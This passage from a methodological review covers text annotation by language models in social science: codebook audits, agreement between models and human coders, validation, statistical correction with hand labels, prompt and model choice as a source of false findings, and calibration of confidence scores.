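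The examples can also override the codebook. When Mishra and colleagues moved every definition to a different name but left the old labels on the examples, Mistral's F1, measured against the new definitions, was between 0.02 and 0.03 on the three datasets. When they relabelled the examples to match, it rose to between 0.49 and 0.70. A team that revises a definition halfway through a project therefore has to revise its examples and training data too, or the model will probably keep applying the old rule. They didn't test whether a model can adopt a new boundary between two categories, which is the change researchers make most often.

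### When the codebook is at fault

A model may assign a wrong label because the rules are unclear rather than because it failed to follow them. Tai and Li give an example from a 2025 study of European Council summits, in which Tom Hunter sorted politicians' statements by whether the speaker claimed credit for an outcome, shared credit with the European Union or other governments, shifted blame, or merely described what happened. Hunter reported a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training coders and refining the codebook. When other researchers gave the published codebook to independent coders, alpha was about 0.43. Some of the rules evidently existed only in the original team's training sessions and discussions, which a language model can't access either.

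Tai and Li therefore propose an audit of the codebook before a model labels the full collection. It has five steps:

1. Run the model on a set of hand-coded texts and calculate precision, recall and F1 for each category. Pick out a category whose F1 is clearly the lowest, and one whose precision and recall differ most.
2. Find out which categories the model confuses with these.
3. For each common confusion, read five to ten of the affected texts alongside the codebook, the human label and the model's label, and decide what caused the error.
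4. Rewrite the codebook only where the text of the codebook is the cause, one entry at a time.
5. Test the original and each revised version on other hand-coded texts, and don't use these results to make further changes.

The third step ends in one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | What the reviewer finds | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | The codebook clearly supports the human label | Improve the prompt or the model |
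| Codebook defect | The rules are incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory, but the construct settles the matter | Clarify the entry |
| Doubtful reference label | The codebook supports the model's label, or similar texts have different human labels | Report it and leave the codebook alone |
| Missing substantive rule | Nothing in the construct's definition decides the case | Ask the experts who own the construct |

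The reviewer can read the model's rationale at this stage, but Tai and Li treat it only as supplementary information.

In the credit-claiming study, Llama-3.3-70B used the descriptive category too often. It labelled 70 of 172 statements descriptive, but 29 of these claimed credit, shared it or shifted blame according to the human labels. The codebook was inconsistent about statements on the future. One passage classed wishes, such as what Europe "must" or "should" do, as descriptive, while the general guidance allowed speakers to claim credit for future outcomes. "Europe must adopt the plan that our government proposed" would fit both. Tai and Li judged this a codebook defect and added the rule that such a statement is descriptive only if it credits no specific actor. The table gives the F1 on 321 other statements.

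| Category | Original codebook | Revised codebook |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming credit | 0.709 | 0.748 |
| Sharing credit | 0.589 | 0.653 |
| Shifting blame | 0.682 | 0.711 |
| Descriptive | 0.623 | 0.605 |
| Average | 0.651 | 0.679 |

The improvement is modest, and only the gain for shared credit is clearly larger than chance would produce. In the violence codebook, Tai and Li narrowed the rule for assassinations and rewrote the entry for the leftover category, "other", which had been defined mainly by what it was not. On 1,045 new reports, F1 rose from 0.43 to 0.54 for "other" and from 0.73 to 0.77 for riots, whose entry they had not edited. The average F1 hardly changed.

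Some of the reference labels for the violence reports are also doubtful. Tai and Li list six reports of security forces attacking militants' or outlaws' hideouts and houses. Human coders labelled three of them as attacks on civilians and three as attacks on combatants, while Llama labelled all six as attacks on combatants. Rewriting the definition to raise F1 on these reports would have meant fitting the codebook to inconsistent labels.

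It is harder to tell a codebook defect from a missing rule. When Tai and Li repeated the audit with Google's Gemma 4, they found a different problem. The codebook had no rule for labeling statements that credit both the speaker's government and the European Union for the same outcome. Tai and Li added a rule that these count as shared credit and tested it on both models. It raised Gemma's F1 for shared credit by 0.044 but lowered Llama's by 0.029 and Llama's average by 0.035. If the four verdicts are applied strictly, this could count as a question that the codebook left open and only Hunter could answer.

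Tai and Li caution that a higher F1 means the new wording helps this model reproduce the existing human labels, not that the new rule is right. They suggest having independent people apply the old and new versions. For the credit-claiming codebook, that experiment could show whether a few added sentences would close part of the gap between 0.43 and 0.78.

### Sending experts to the texts that divide the models

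An audit of this kind needs hand-coded texts, which a new project doesn't have. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, look for unclear rules by letting several models label the same unlabelled texts. Their measure of disagreement for one text is

D = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ ÷ log₂ n

where n is the number of models and pₖ is the share of them that chose label k. D is 0 if all the models agree and 1 if they all choose different labels. If six models split three against three, D is 1 ÷ 2.58 = 0.39.

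He and colleagues tried this on a project in which two education experts were labelling what tutors do in online mathematics lessons. The codebook had 29 types of tutoring move, and the experts had spent six months improving it in weekly meetings. He and colleagues went back to the earliest version, had six models from different companies apply it to 6,595 new utterances, and picked out cases of strong disagreement. They compared three ways of using the experts' time. The experts edited revisions proposed by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, answered its questions about unclear rules, or labelled disputed utterances and explained their labels. In the last two cases, GPT-5.6 Sol used their responses to rewrite the codebook.

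To compare the codebooks, the six models applied each one to 4,032 utterances that the experts had labelled during the six months. The table shows the best version of each method.

| Codebook | Time per expert | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest version | – | 53.4 |
| Rewritten by the model alone | none | 53.1 |
| Experts edited the model's revisions | 0.9 hours | 53.7 |
| Experts answered questions | 3.0 hours | 60.5 |
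| Experts labelled disputed cases and gave reasons | 2.8 hours | 64.9 |
| Experts' own final version | about 300 hours for the whole project | 57.8 |

The model made no progress on its own, probably because it could detect that a boundary was unclear but could not determine where the experts wanted it. Editing its proposals helped little. The experts' own rationales helped most, especially for the ten labels on which the models disagreed most, where F1 rose from 0.30 to 0.57.

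The experiment shows that experts know rules they haven't written down, even after six months of writing, and that explaining difficult cases brings those rules out. It doesn't show that three hours can replace six months. The two experts did these tasks after finishing the project, so their reasons drew on what they had learned from it, and the models' labels had to match decisions that the same two people had made. He and colleagues studied only one project. They also warn that a codebook optimised for models may be harder for people to use, and that shortening the process may leave researchers with less understanding of the data.

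### Labels from models and from people

If models and people have trouble with the same texts, a disagreement between them doesn't show which is wrong. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, argue that recent models and attentive human coders are indistinguishable in how they agree and disagree. They took one yes/no concept, such as negative campaigning or moral rhetoric, from each of 14 published political science studies and drew 100 texts for each concept. The three authors, all doctoral students, and 13 models each labelled every text using the same codebooks. The authors did not discuss difficult cases with one another, because the models could not have joined in.

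In the seven studies where the three people agreed more, their average alpha was 0.61. Every model except Mistral-7B, the oldest, had an alpha with a person of 0.47 to 0.64. In the other seven studies, the people's alpha was 0.28, and the same models had alphas of 0.29 to 0.44 with a person. The models also disagreed with one another most on the texts that the people disagreed about.

To test whether unclear rules caused this, the researchers rewrote one codebook with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the three authors (alpha) rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached an alpha between 0.54 and 0.64 with them. Mistral-7B and another small model got worse, perhaps because the longer instructions were too complex for them. The researchers also had 165 crowdworkers label 20 texts each. The crowdworkers too disagreed more on the difficult texts,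 but they consistently agreed less with the three authors than the models did.

The finding depends on who the human coders were. Nakamura and colleagues did the coding themselves, without training in the 14 codebooks, which they had reconstructed from the published articles with the help of GPT-5.5. On one concept, emotive rhetoric, their alpha was −0.02, no better than chance. They acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more. In Hunter's study, coders who had training and discussion reached an alpha of 0.78, while those with only the written rules reached 0.43. Models may therefore match people who have only the codebook but still fall short of a team that has learned to apply it together.

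Still, the result changes how researchers should treat a disputed label. Nakamura and colleagues recommend using disagreement among models to choose which texts people should review, and rewriting the codebook until clearer rules no longer help. If some texts remain ambiguous, they propose reporting a range instead of forcing a decision on each one. If 250 of 1,000 comments are clearly uncivil and another 100 are ambiguous, the share of uncivil comments is between 25 and 35 percent.

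Looking for disagreement between coders misses any problem that affects them all in the same way. A model that shared the crowdworkers' bias against African American English would have agreed with them, and it could have written a fluent reason for each label, citing the vulgar word and the codebook's rule against vulgarity.

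## Justifying labels by validation and error correction

Many social scientists justify a classifier's labels by comparing them with other evidence. If the labels hold up, they use the classifier as a measuring instrument and don't require anyone to understand how it works. The political scientists Justin Grimmer and Brandon Stewart gave this position its slogan in 2013, when they told users of automated text analysis to "validate, validate, validate".

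Birkenmaier, Lechner and Wagner (2023) explain in *ValiTex* that no text classifier rests on a correct theory of language. Researchers use these programs because they have worked on similar problems, or because nothing else can handle so many texts. Since this justifies the programs by their results, researchers need new results whenever they move to a new kind of text. For example, the formula for integrative complexity failed on online comments after its users had validated it on parliamentary speeches. People who hold this view reject the argument that a label can support a finding only if someone knows which features produced it.

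### Three kinds of evidence

ValiTex is a checklist of 28 steps, grouped by three kinds of evidence. Birkenmaier and colleagues mark each step as recommended, optional or irrelevant for each of seven ways of analysing text.

| Evidence | What researchers have to show | Examples of recommended steps |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive | The measure follows from theory | Define the construct, justify the choice of texts and method |
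| Structural | The classifier and its output make sense | Inspect predictive features, read the highest-scoring texts, compare errors across groups |
| External | The labels agree with independent information | Compare the labels with a hand-coded test set |

One of the eighteen structural steps is to explain the classifier by using LIME or a similar method to see which words it relies on. A classifier of populism, for example, should rely on words like "elite" and "establishment". The checklist's standard for passing this step is "subjective assessment", so the step tests whether an explanation is plausible. Since the participants in Rahimi and Jain's experiment accepted half of the fake explanations, a sensible list of words is weak evidence in a classifier's favour.

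Researchers disagree about how much a close match with hand labels proves. Grimmer and two co-authors argued in a 2022 textbook that it might be sufficient. Birkenmaier and colleagues reply that a gold standard can hardly be attained for social constructs, so researchers always need the other two kinds of evidence too. The toxicity classifiers that mislabelled African American English support this reply, because their labels closely matched those of coders who had the same bias.

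ValiTex has no checklist for closed commercial services such as Perspective or ChatGPT. Birkenmaier and colleagues generally avoid them because the owner can change the model without anyone noticing. They don't apply this rule consistently, since their example of labelling from instructions is GPT-3, which OpenAI offered only as a service.

### Checking the labels, the model and the final scores

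Published studies often skip most of these steps. In *Toward a framework for creating trustworthy measures with supervised machine learning*, Park and Montgomery (2025) reviewed the 14 articles from 2020 to 2023 in two leading political science journals that trained a classifier to measure a concept in texts. Thirteen reported some check of the model, usually its accuracy on the texts used to build it. Six inspected the model's features or took a similar step, and only four assessed the quality of the training labels. Nine did not validate the final scores, though these were often the study's main variable.

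Park and Montgomery therefore ask for checks at three points, and demonstrate them on the tone of 89,279 statements by US senators in confirmation hearings. They drew 3,600 paragraphs at random and divided them into four groups:

- Crowdworkers compared pairs of paragraphs and chose the more positive one. A statistical model turned their 25,000 choices into a score for each paragraph, and 2,900 of these paragraphs served only for training.
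- For another 100, Park and Montgomery also scored the tone themselves. Their scores correlated with the crowd's at 0.81, which validated the labels.
- They held back 500 crowd-scored paragraphs from training. The classifier's predictions correlated with the crowd's scores at 0.76, which validated the model.
- They kept the last 100 out of every earlier step. The final scores correlated with their own at 0.74, which validated the measure.

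The separate groups of texts matter because researchers usually try many settings and keep the best one. A setting can score highest partly by luck on the texts used for the comparison, and only testing it on untouched texts shows how much of its lead was luck.

Park and Montgomery also tested whether the scores behaved as theory predicts. Senators were more negative towards nominees of the other party's president, as expected. Tone became more negative over the years, but less clearly than expected, and Park and Montgomery did not count this against the measure. Such a test is weak unless researchers decide in advance which result would make them give up the measure. They also can't use a pattern to validate a measure and then present the same pattern as a discovery.

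Park and Montgomery write that validating a model's inputs and outputs becomes even more important if nobody can tell which words drive its predictions. They take no side in the debate about readable models.

### Correcting a count with hand-coded texts

Validation measures a classifier's errors, but most researchers then analyse the labels as if they were error-free. This can invalidate a study's statistical conclusions even when the classifier is accurate. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) reports a simulation in which the labels were 90 percent accurate, but the 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from them contained the true value only 40 percent of the time.

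Their remedy, design-based supervised learning (DSL), uses the hand-coded texts to correct the result. Each text gets a corrected label:

corrected label = predicted label + (R ÷ p) × (human label − predicted label)

Here R is 1 if coders labelled the text and 0 if they didn't, and p is the probability that the researcher would select the text for coding.

Suppose that a classifier flags 2,000 of 10,000 comments as uncivil, or 20 percent. The researcher draws 500 comments at random for hand coding, so p is 0.05 and 1 ÷ p is 20. The classifier had flagged 100 of the 500. The coders find that 60 of these are uncivil and 40 are civil, and that the classifier missed 20 uncivil comments among the other 400. The corrected labels are as follows:

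- The 9,500 comments without hand labels keep their predicted labels, as do the 440 on which coders and classifier agree.
- Each of the 40 false alarms gets 1 + 20 × (0 − 1) = −19.
- Each of the 20 missed comments gets 0 + 20 × (1 − 0) = 20.

The correction therefore subtracts 800 from the total of 2,000 and adds 400. The new total is 1,600, so 16 percent of the comments are uncivil.

A label of −19 means nothing for a single comment. It appears because each hand-coded comment represents 20 comments, most of which nobody has read. DSL can correct shares, averages and regression results, but it can't identify which uncoded comments have the wrong label.

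The method works however bad the classifier is. The formula can be rearranged as

corrected label = (R ÷ p) × human label + (1 − R ÷ p) × predicted label

R equals 1 with probability p, so R ÷ p is 1 on average. The first term therefore equals the human label on average, and the second equals 0, which removes the classifier's errors. The researcher has to know p for every text, and p can never be zero. A team may code a larger share of the flagged comments than of the others as long as it records the probabilities, but it can't use whichever comments caught its attention.

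In the example, the classifier doesn't change the estimate, since the coders found 80 uncivil comments in 500, which is also 16 percent, but it can make the estimate more precise. The hand labels alone give a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points, and the calculation above reduces it only to 3.1. Egami and colleagues do better by first training a second model on the hand-coded texts, which predicts the human label from the classifier's label and any other useful information. They never apply this model to texts it was trained on. Here it would learn that a flagged comment has a 0.6 probability of being uncivil and an unflagged one 0.05. Using these probabilities as the predicted labels reduces the margin to about 2.6 points. Without the classifier, the team would have to code about 760 comments to reach that margin, 260 more than they did.

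Design-based supervised learning (DSL) reduces error more when the classifier is more accurate. When Egami and colleagues predicted which bills in Congress concerned the economy, DSL's typical error was 14 percent smaller than that of hand labels alone. When they showed the language model five examples first, the reduction grew to 31 percent.

They also estimated how common each label was in 17 datasets, using 100 hand labels per dataset and the open language model Flan-UL2 as the classifier. The table shows results for four of the datasets. Coverage is the share of 95 percent confidence intervals that contain the true value, so it should be about 95 percent.

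| Task | Model's accuracy (%) | Coverage, uncorrected | Coverage, DSL | Typical error in points, hand labels only | Typical error in points, DSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 77.6 | 0.6 | 96.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Emotion | 70.3 | 67.2 | 94.0 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Toxicity | 56.6 | 0.0 | 94.8 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Hate speech | 35.9 | 17.4 | 94.1 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

DSL corrected the intervals in all four cases, but the inaccurate labels for toxicity and hate speech added almost nothing to the hand labels. The economists Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) similarly argue in *Large Language Models* that a language model's uncorrected output is not enough for valid estimates.

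### Errors that create a difference between groups

Suppose now that half of the 10,000 comments come from site A and half from site B, and that the hand-coded sample contains 250 from each.

| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncivil according to the coders | 40 (16%) | 40 (16%) |
| Uncivil and flagged | 30 | 30 |
| Civil but flagged | 35 | 5 |
| Flagged in total | 65 (26%) | 35 (14%) |

The totals are the same as before, and the classifier's accuracy over both sites is 88 percent. But 35 of the 40 false alarms are on site A, perhaps because its users swear in a friendly way. If this pattern holds in all 10,000 comments, the classifier's labels show a gap of 12 points between two equally uncivil sites. That gap is about fifteen times its standard error, so it would pass any significance test, and collecting more comments would make the false result look even more certain.

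Applying a single correction to the whole collection doesn't narrow the gap between the sites. Subtracting four points from both gives 22 and 10 percent, still 12 points apart. DSL attaches each correction to a particular comment, so the corrections for the 35 false alarms on site A affect only site A's share. The corrected share is 16 percent for both sites. But the margin of error for the difference is about six points, so a study with this sample would probably miss a real difference of three points.

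Language models make errors that could produce such a gap. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained one classifier of anti-immigrant hostility on 25,974 labels from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which cost $43, and another on 3,800 human labels, which cost $316. The two classifiers had similar F1 scores, but the one trained on GPT-5.2's labels predicted hostility too often, mostly in discussions where it is hard to tell hostility from criticism of immigration policy. A researcher who used that classifier to compare a policy forum with a sports forum could overstate the hostility in the policy forum.

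### Choosing a model and a prompt until the result appears

With a prompted model, every change of model or wording also creates a new classifier with new errors. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often such errors change a study's conclusion. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets and had 18 language models label the texts with at least five prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They ran each test with the human labels and with each set of machine labels, and counted an error whenever the two results disagreed about statistical significance or the direction of a significant difference.

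| Source of labels | Found a false difference (%) | Missed a real one (%) | Reversed a real one (%) | Overall risk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 | 32 | 4 | 31 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 26 | 32 | 5 | 32 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 26 | 59 | 16 | 50 |
| Random labels | 8 | 93 | 4 | 53 |

The overall risk is half the sum of the other three columns, which gives true and false hypotheses equal weight. The best models led to a wrong conclusion about one time in three, and the smallest models did little better than random labels.

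These errors were accidental, but a researcher who wanted a particular result could also search for a model and prompt that produced it. For 94 percent of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. For 98 percent of the real differences, some combination hid the difference, and for 68 percent some combination reversed it. Even with only the seven best models, some combination produced a false difference for 70 percent of the hypotheses. A reader who sees only the final prompt can't tell whether the researcher chose it honestly or searched for the result. Baumann and colleagues therefore want researchers to register their models and prompts in advance and to report every combination they tried.

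The figure of one in three needs some care because human labels from a new sample of texts would also change some conclusions, especially where the result is close to the significance threshold, which is where the machine labels did worst. Baumann and colleagues report that their estimates remain largely stable when they allow for this. They also found that agreement among human coders did not predict the risk. However, they had removed the texts on which coders disagreed, so most tasks with a known alpha had an alpha of 1, and the comparison is weak evidence about whether agreement matters.

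Without correction, combining human and machine labels produced false differences in 30 to 38 percent of cases. DSL reduced these errors considerably, and a related method, confidence-driven inference, kept them near the usual 5 percent with as few as 100 hand labels. But both methods raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points. The six-point margin in the example of the two sites reflects the same effect.

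Baumann and colleagues conclude that 100 human labels control false positives better than 100,000 machine labels, but a test on 100 texts rarely finds any difference, real or false. With 1,000 human labels and no machine labels, the overall risk was about 20 percent, the lowest of any approach. Their datasets had at most about 10,000 texts and often far fewer, so 1,000 human labels sometimes covered more than half of a collection and left the machine labels little to add. A good classifier should add more in a collection of millions.

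### How accurate language models are as coders in 2026

The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) tested 19 newer ones, including GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and several Claude models, on 18 labelling tasks with 7,977 texts. The tasks and texts come from a 2023 benchmark by Ziems and colleagues, which allows a comparison over three years. The table shows macro-F1, the average F1 over all labels, multiplied by 100.

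| Task | Random guessing | Fine-tuned RoBERTa | GPT-4 in 2023 | Best of 19 models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit hate | 16.7 | 62.5 | 3.7 | 59.7 |
| Misinformation | 50.0 | 81.6 | 26.9 | 83.9 |
| Ideology of news articles | 33.3 | 85.1 | 51.5 | 82.6 |
| Stance | 33.3 | 36.1 | 76.0 | 75.8 |
| Politeness | 33.3 | 75.8 | 59.7 | 67.8 |
| Empathy | 33.3 | 71.6 | 6.4 | 31.4 |

The best model of 2026 beat the GPT-4 of 2023 on 16 of the 18 tasks. Some of GPT-4's scores were below random guessing, which suggests problems with the format of its answers, so the table probably exaggerates the progress. A fine-tuned RoBERTa, a design from 2019, still won on 9 of the 17 tasks for which Ziems and colleagues had released a score. The last column also overstates the language models' performance, because it shows the winner for each task, chosen after the fact.

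However, Ibrahim and Zaki used the 2023 benchmark's prompts, which mostly left out the definitions of the labels. This put the language models at a disadvantage, because they had to infer the definitions from the label names, while RoBERTa could learn them from thousands of examples. The language models might do better with a full codebook.

Language models do very well on some other tasks. In *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding*, Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues had them read whole party manifestos and place the parties on six policy scales. The scores typically correlated with expert surveys at 0.87 to 0.92, about as closely as two expert surveys would correlate with each other. The models' scores differed from the experts' on decentralisation, where parties avoid stating unpopular positions in their manifestos. A party's stance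 on taxes runs through a whole manifesto, so misreading one sentence has little effect on its score, but misreading a single comment can give that comment the wrong label.

### Whether confidence scores show which labels to trust

If a classifier reported how likely each label was to be right, researchers could keep the labels most likely to be right and send the others to coders. Ibrahim and Zaki studied decision models, a new kind of program built for this purpose. A decision model takes a question with a fixed list of answers and returns a choice, a probability for every answer and a confidence score, without writing any text. The first commercial one, TypeSafe's Jev, appeared in September 2026. Jev labelled all 7,977 texts for $0.21, while the 19 language models cost between $0.34 and $62.99. Jev scored below the best language model on 14 of the 15 tasks that Ibrahim and Zaki had set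 aside for the main comparison, typically by 11.6 points of macro-F1.

A confidence score is calibrated if labels with a confidence of 0.8 are right 80 percent of the time. To measure this, Ibrahim and Zaki sorted the labels into 15 bins by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

error = Σ (share of labels in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Suppose a classifier assigns 60 of 100 labels a confidence of 0.95 and gets 57 right, and assigns the other 40 a confidence of 0.85 and gets 24 right. Accuracy equals confidence in the first bin and is 0.25 lower in the second, so the expected calibration error is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10.

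Jev's median error was 0.157. The 19 language models had to state a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer, and 16 of them had a larger error than Jev. The exceptions were three Claude models, Opus 5 (0.066), Fable 5.1 (0.073) and Sonnet 5 (0.075). These three results are surprising because earlier research found that language models overstate their confidence when they put it into words.

Confidence scores can have a low calibration error and still be useless for sorting labels. A classifier that gives every label a confidence of 0.4 and is right 40 percent of the time has an error of zero, but its scores can't separate good labels from bad ones. One small open decision model had a lower error than Jev (0.128), but its scores were almost useless for ranking labels.

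Researchers would mostly use the labels with high confidence. On the median task, 38 percent of Jev's labels had a confidence of at least 0.9, and 81.5 percent of those were right, short of the 85 percent target Ibrahim and Zaki had set in advance. Accuracy varied widely between tasks. For figurative language, 97.5 percent of the confident labels were right, but for predicting toxicity only 61 percent were.

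The worst case was empathy in conversations where people offer each other support. Jev gave 78 percent of these labels a confidence of at least 0.9, but only 38 percent of those were right. Guessing among the three possible answers would be right about a third of the time. A researcher who kept the confident labels and sent the rest to coders would have kept mostly errors. Ibrahim and Zaki had expected trouble with Indian English dialect instead, but Jev's calibration error was lowest there, at 0.063. They conclude that researchers should test confidence scores on hand-coded texts for each construct before relying on them.

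None of the 19 language models beat random guessing on empathy either, so the task's definition of empathy may differ from the everyday one. That would fit a finding by researchers at Caltech, who asked language models to explain in their own words what a concept such as toxicity means. The models labelled texts more accurately when their explanation was close to the dataset's definition. Such an explanation is easy to collect and might have revealed the problem before anyone labelled a text.

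Confidence scores can also undermine the statistical correction. If a team sends only doubtful labels to coders, the confident ones have a selection probability p of zero, so DSL no longer works and nobody discovers errors like those on empathy. Confidence-driven inference avoids this by coding more of the texts whose labels are probably wrong and a few of all the others, and by accounting for the different selection probabilities.

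### When the concept itself is unclear

All these corrections treat the human labels as the truth. Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, distinguish two sources of wrong labels. In an operationalization error, a person or a program applies the definition incorrectly. In a conceptualization error, the codebook's definition leaves out something important, so even a coder who follows it perfectly can produce the wrong label.

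Their example is protest, which four widely used codebooks define in different ways.

| | ACE | ACLED | CAMEO | Crowd Counting Consortium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence by protesters | Included | Excluded | Included as riots | Included |
| Minimum size | "A large number" | Three people | None | None |
| Labour strikes | Included | Excluded | Included | Not coded |

A report that "a group of angry youth smashed the windows of businesses" is therefore labeled a protest in some datasets but not others. Both labels are correct under their datasets' definitions, but a study may need one definition rather than the other. Halterman and Keith imagine a political scientist who thinks that large peaceful protests make it easier for other people to vote against a government. This researcher would have to exclude violent events, because violence may have the opposite effect.

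Suppose that peaceful protests raise the opposition's vote by two points and violent ones lower it by six. If the codebook doesn't mention violence and a quarter of the events labelled as protests are violent, the average effect is 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 6 = 0, and the researcher would conclude that protests make no difference.

Halterman and Keith ran a simulation of this kind 250 times, with 10,000 machine labels and 1,000 hand labels each time, and corrected the results with DSL. When the codebook excluded violence, the estimates were right on average, and more accurate machine labels made them more precise. When the codebook was silent about violence, the estimates were wrong however accurate the machine labels were. The coders had followed their instructions perfectly, so DSL had no coder errors to correct, and a better language model only matched the coders' labels more closely. The result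 follows from the simulation's assumptions and can't show how often real studies have this problem.

Language models make the problem easier to overlook. In a pilot round, human coders ask whether strikes count or how many people make a protest, and the researcher has to decide. A language model given only the question "Is this a protest?" will label a million articles without prompting the researcher to make those decisions. An audit like Tai and Li's can find some of these gaps in the definition, and so can building a classifier. *The repeated adjustment of measurement protocols method for developing high-validity text classifiers* (2025) describes a project that hand-coded 21,815 sentences for misunderstandings between people. Combining the coding with classifier development exposed a problem in the concept itself, which the team then addressed.

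Halterman and Keith propose two tests of whether a codebook is complete. Experts on the subject should agree that it covers every aspect that could affect the result, and two experts who work separately using only the codebook should agree almost perfectly. The second test can't replace the first, because two experts who both assume that protests are peaceful will agree without noticing that the codebook never says so.

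Both tests assume that a complete codebook gives every text one correct label, and Halterman and Keith exclude constructs that are subjective or truly ambiguous. Incivility may be such a construct. If so, the corrected 16 percent in the example is only the share of comments that are uncivil under one team's definition.
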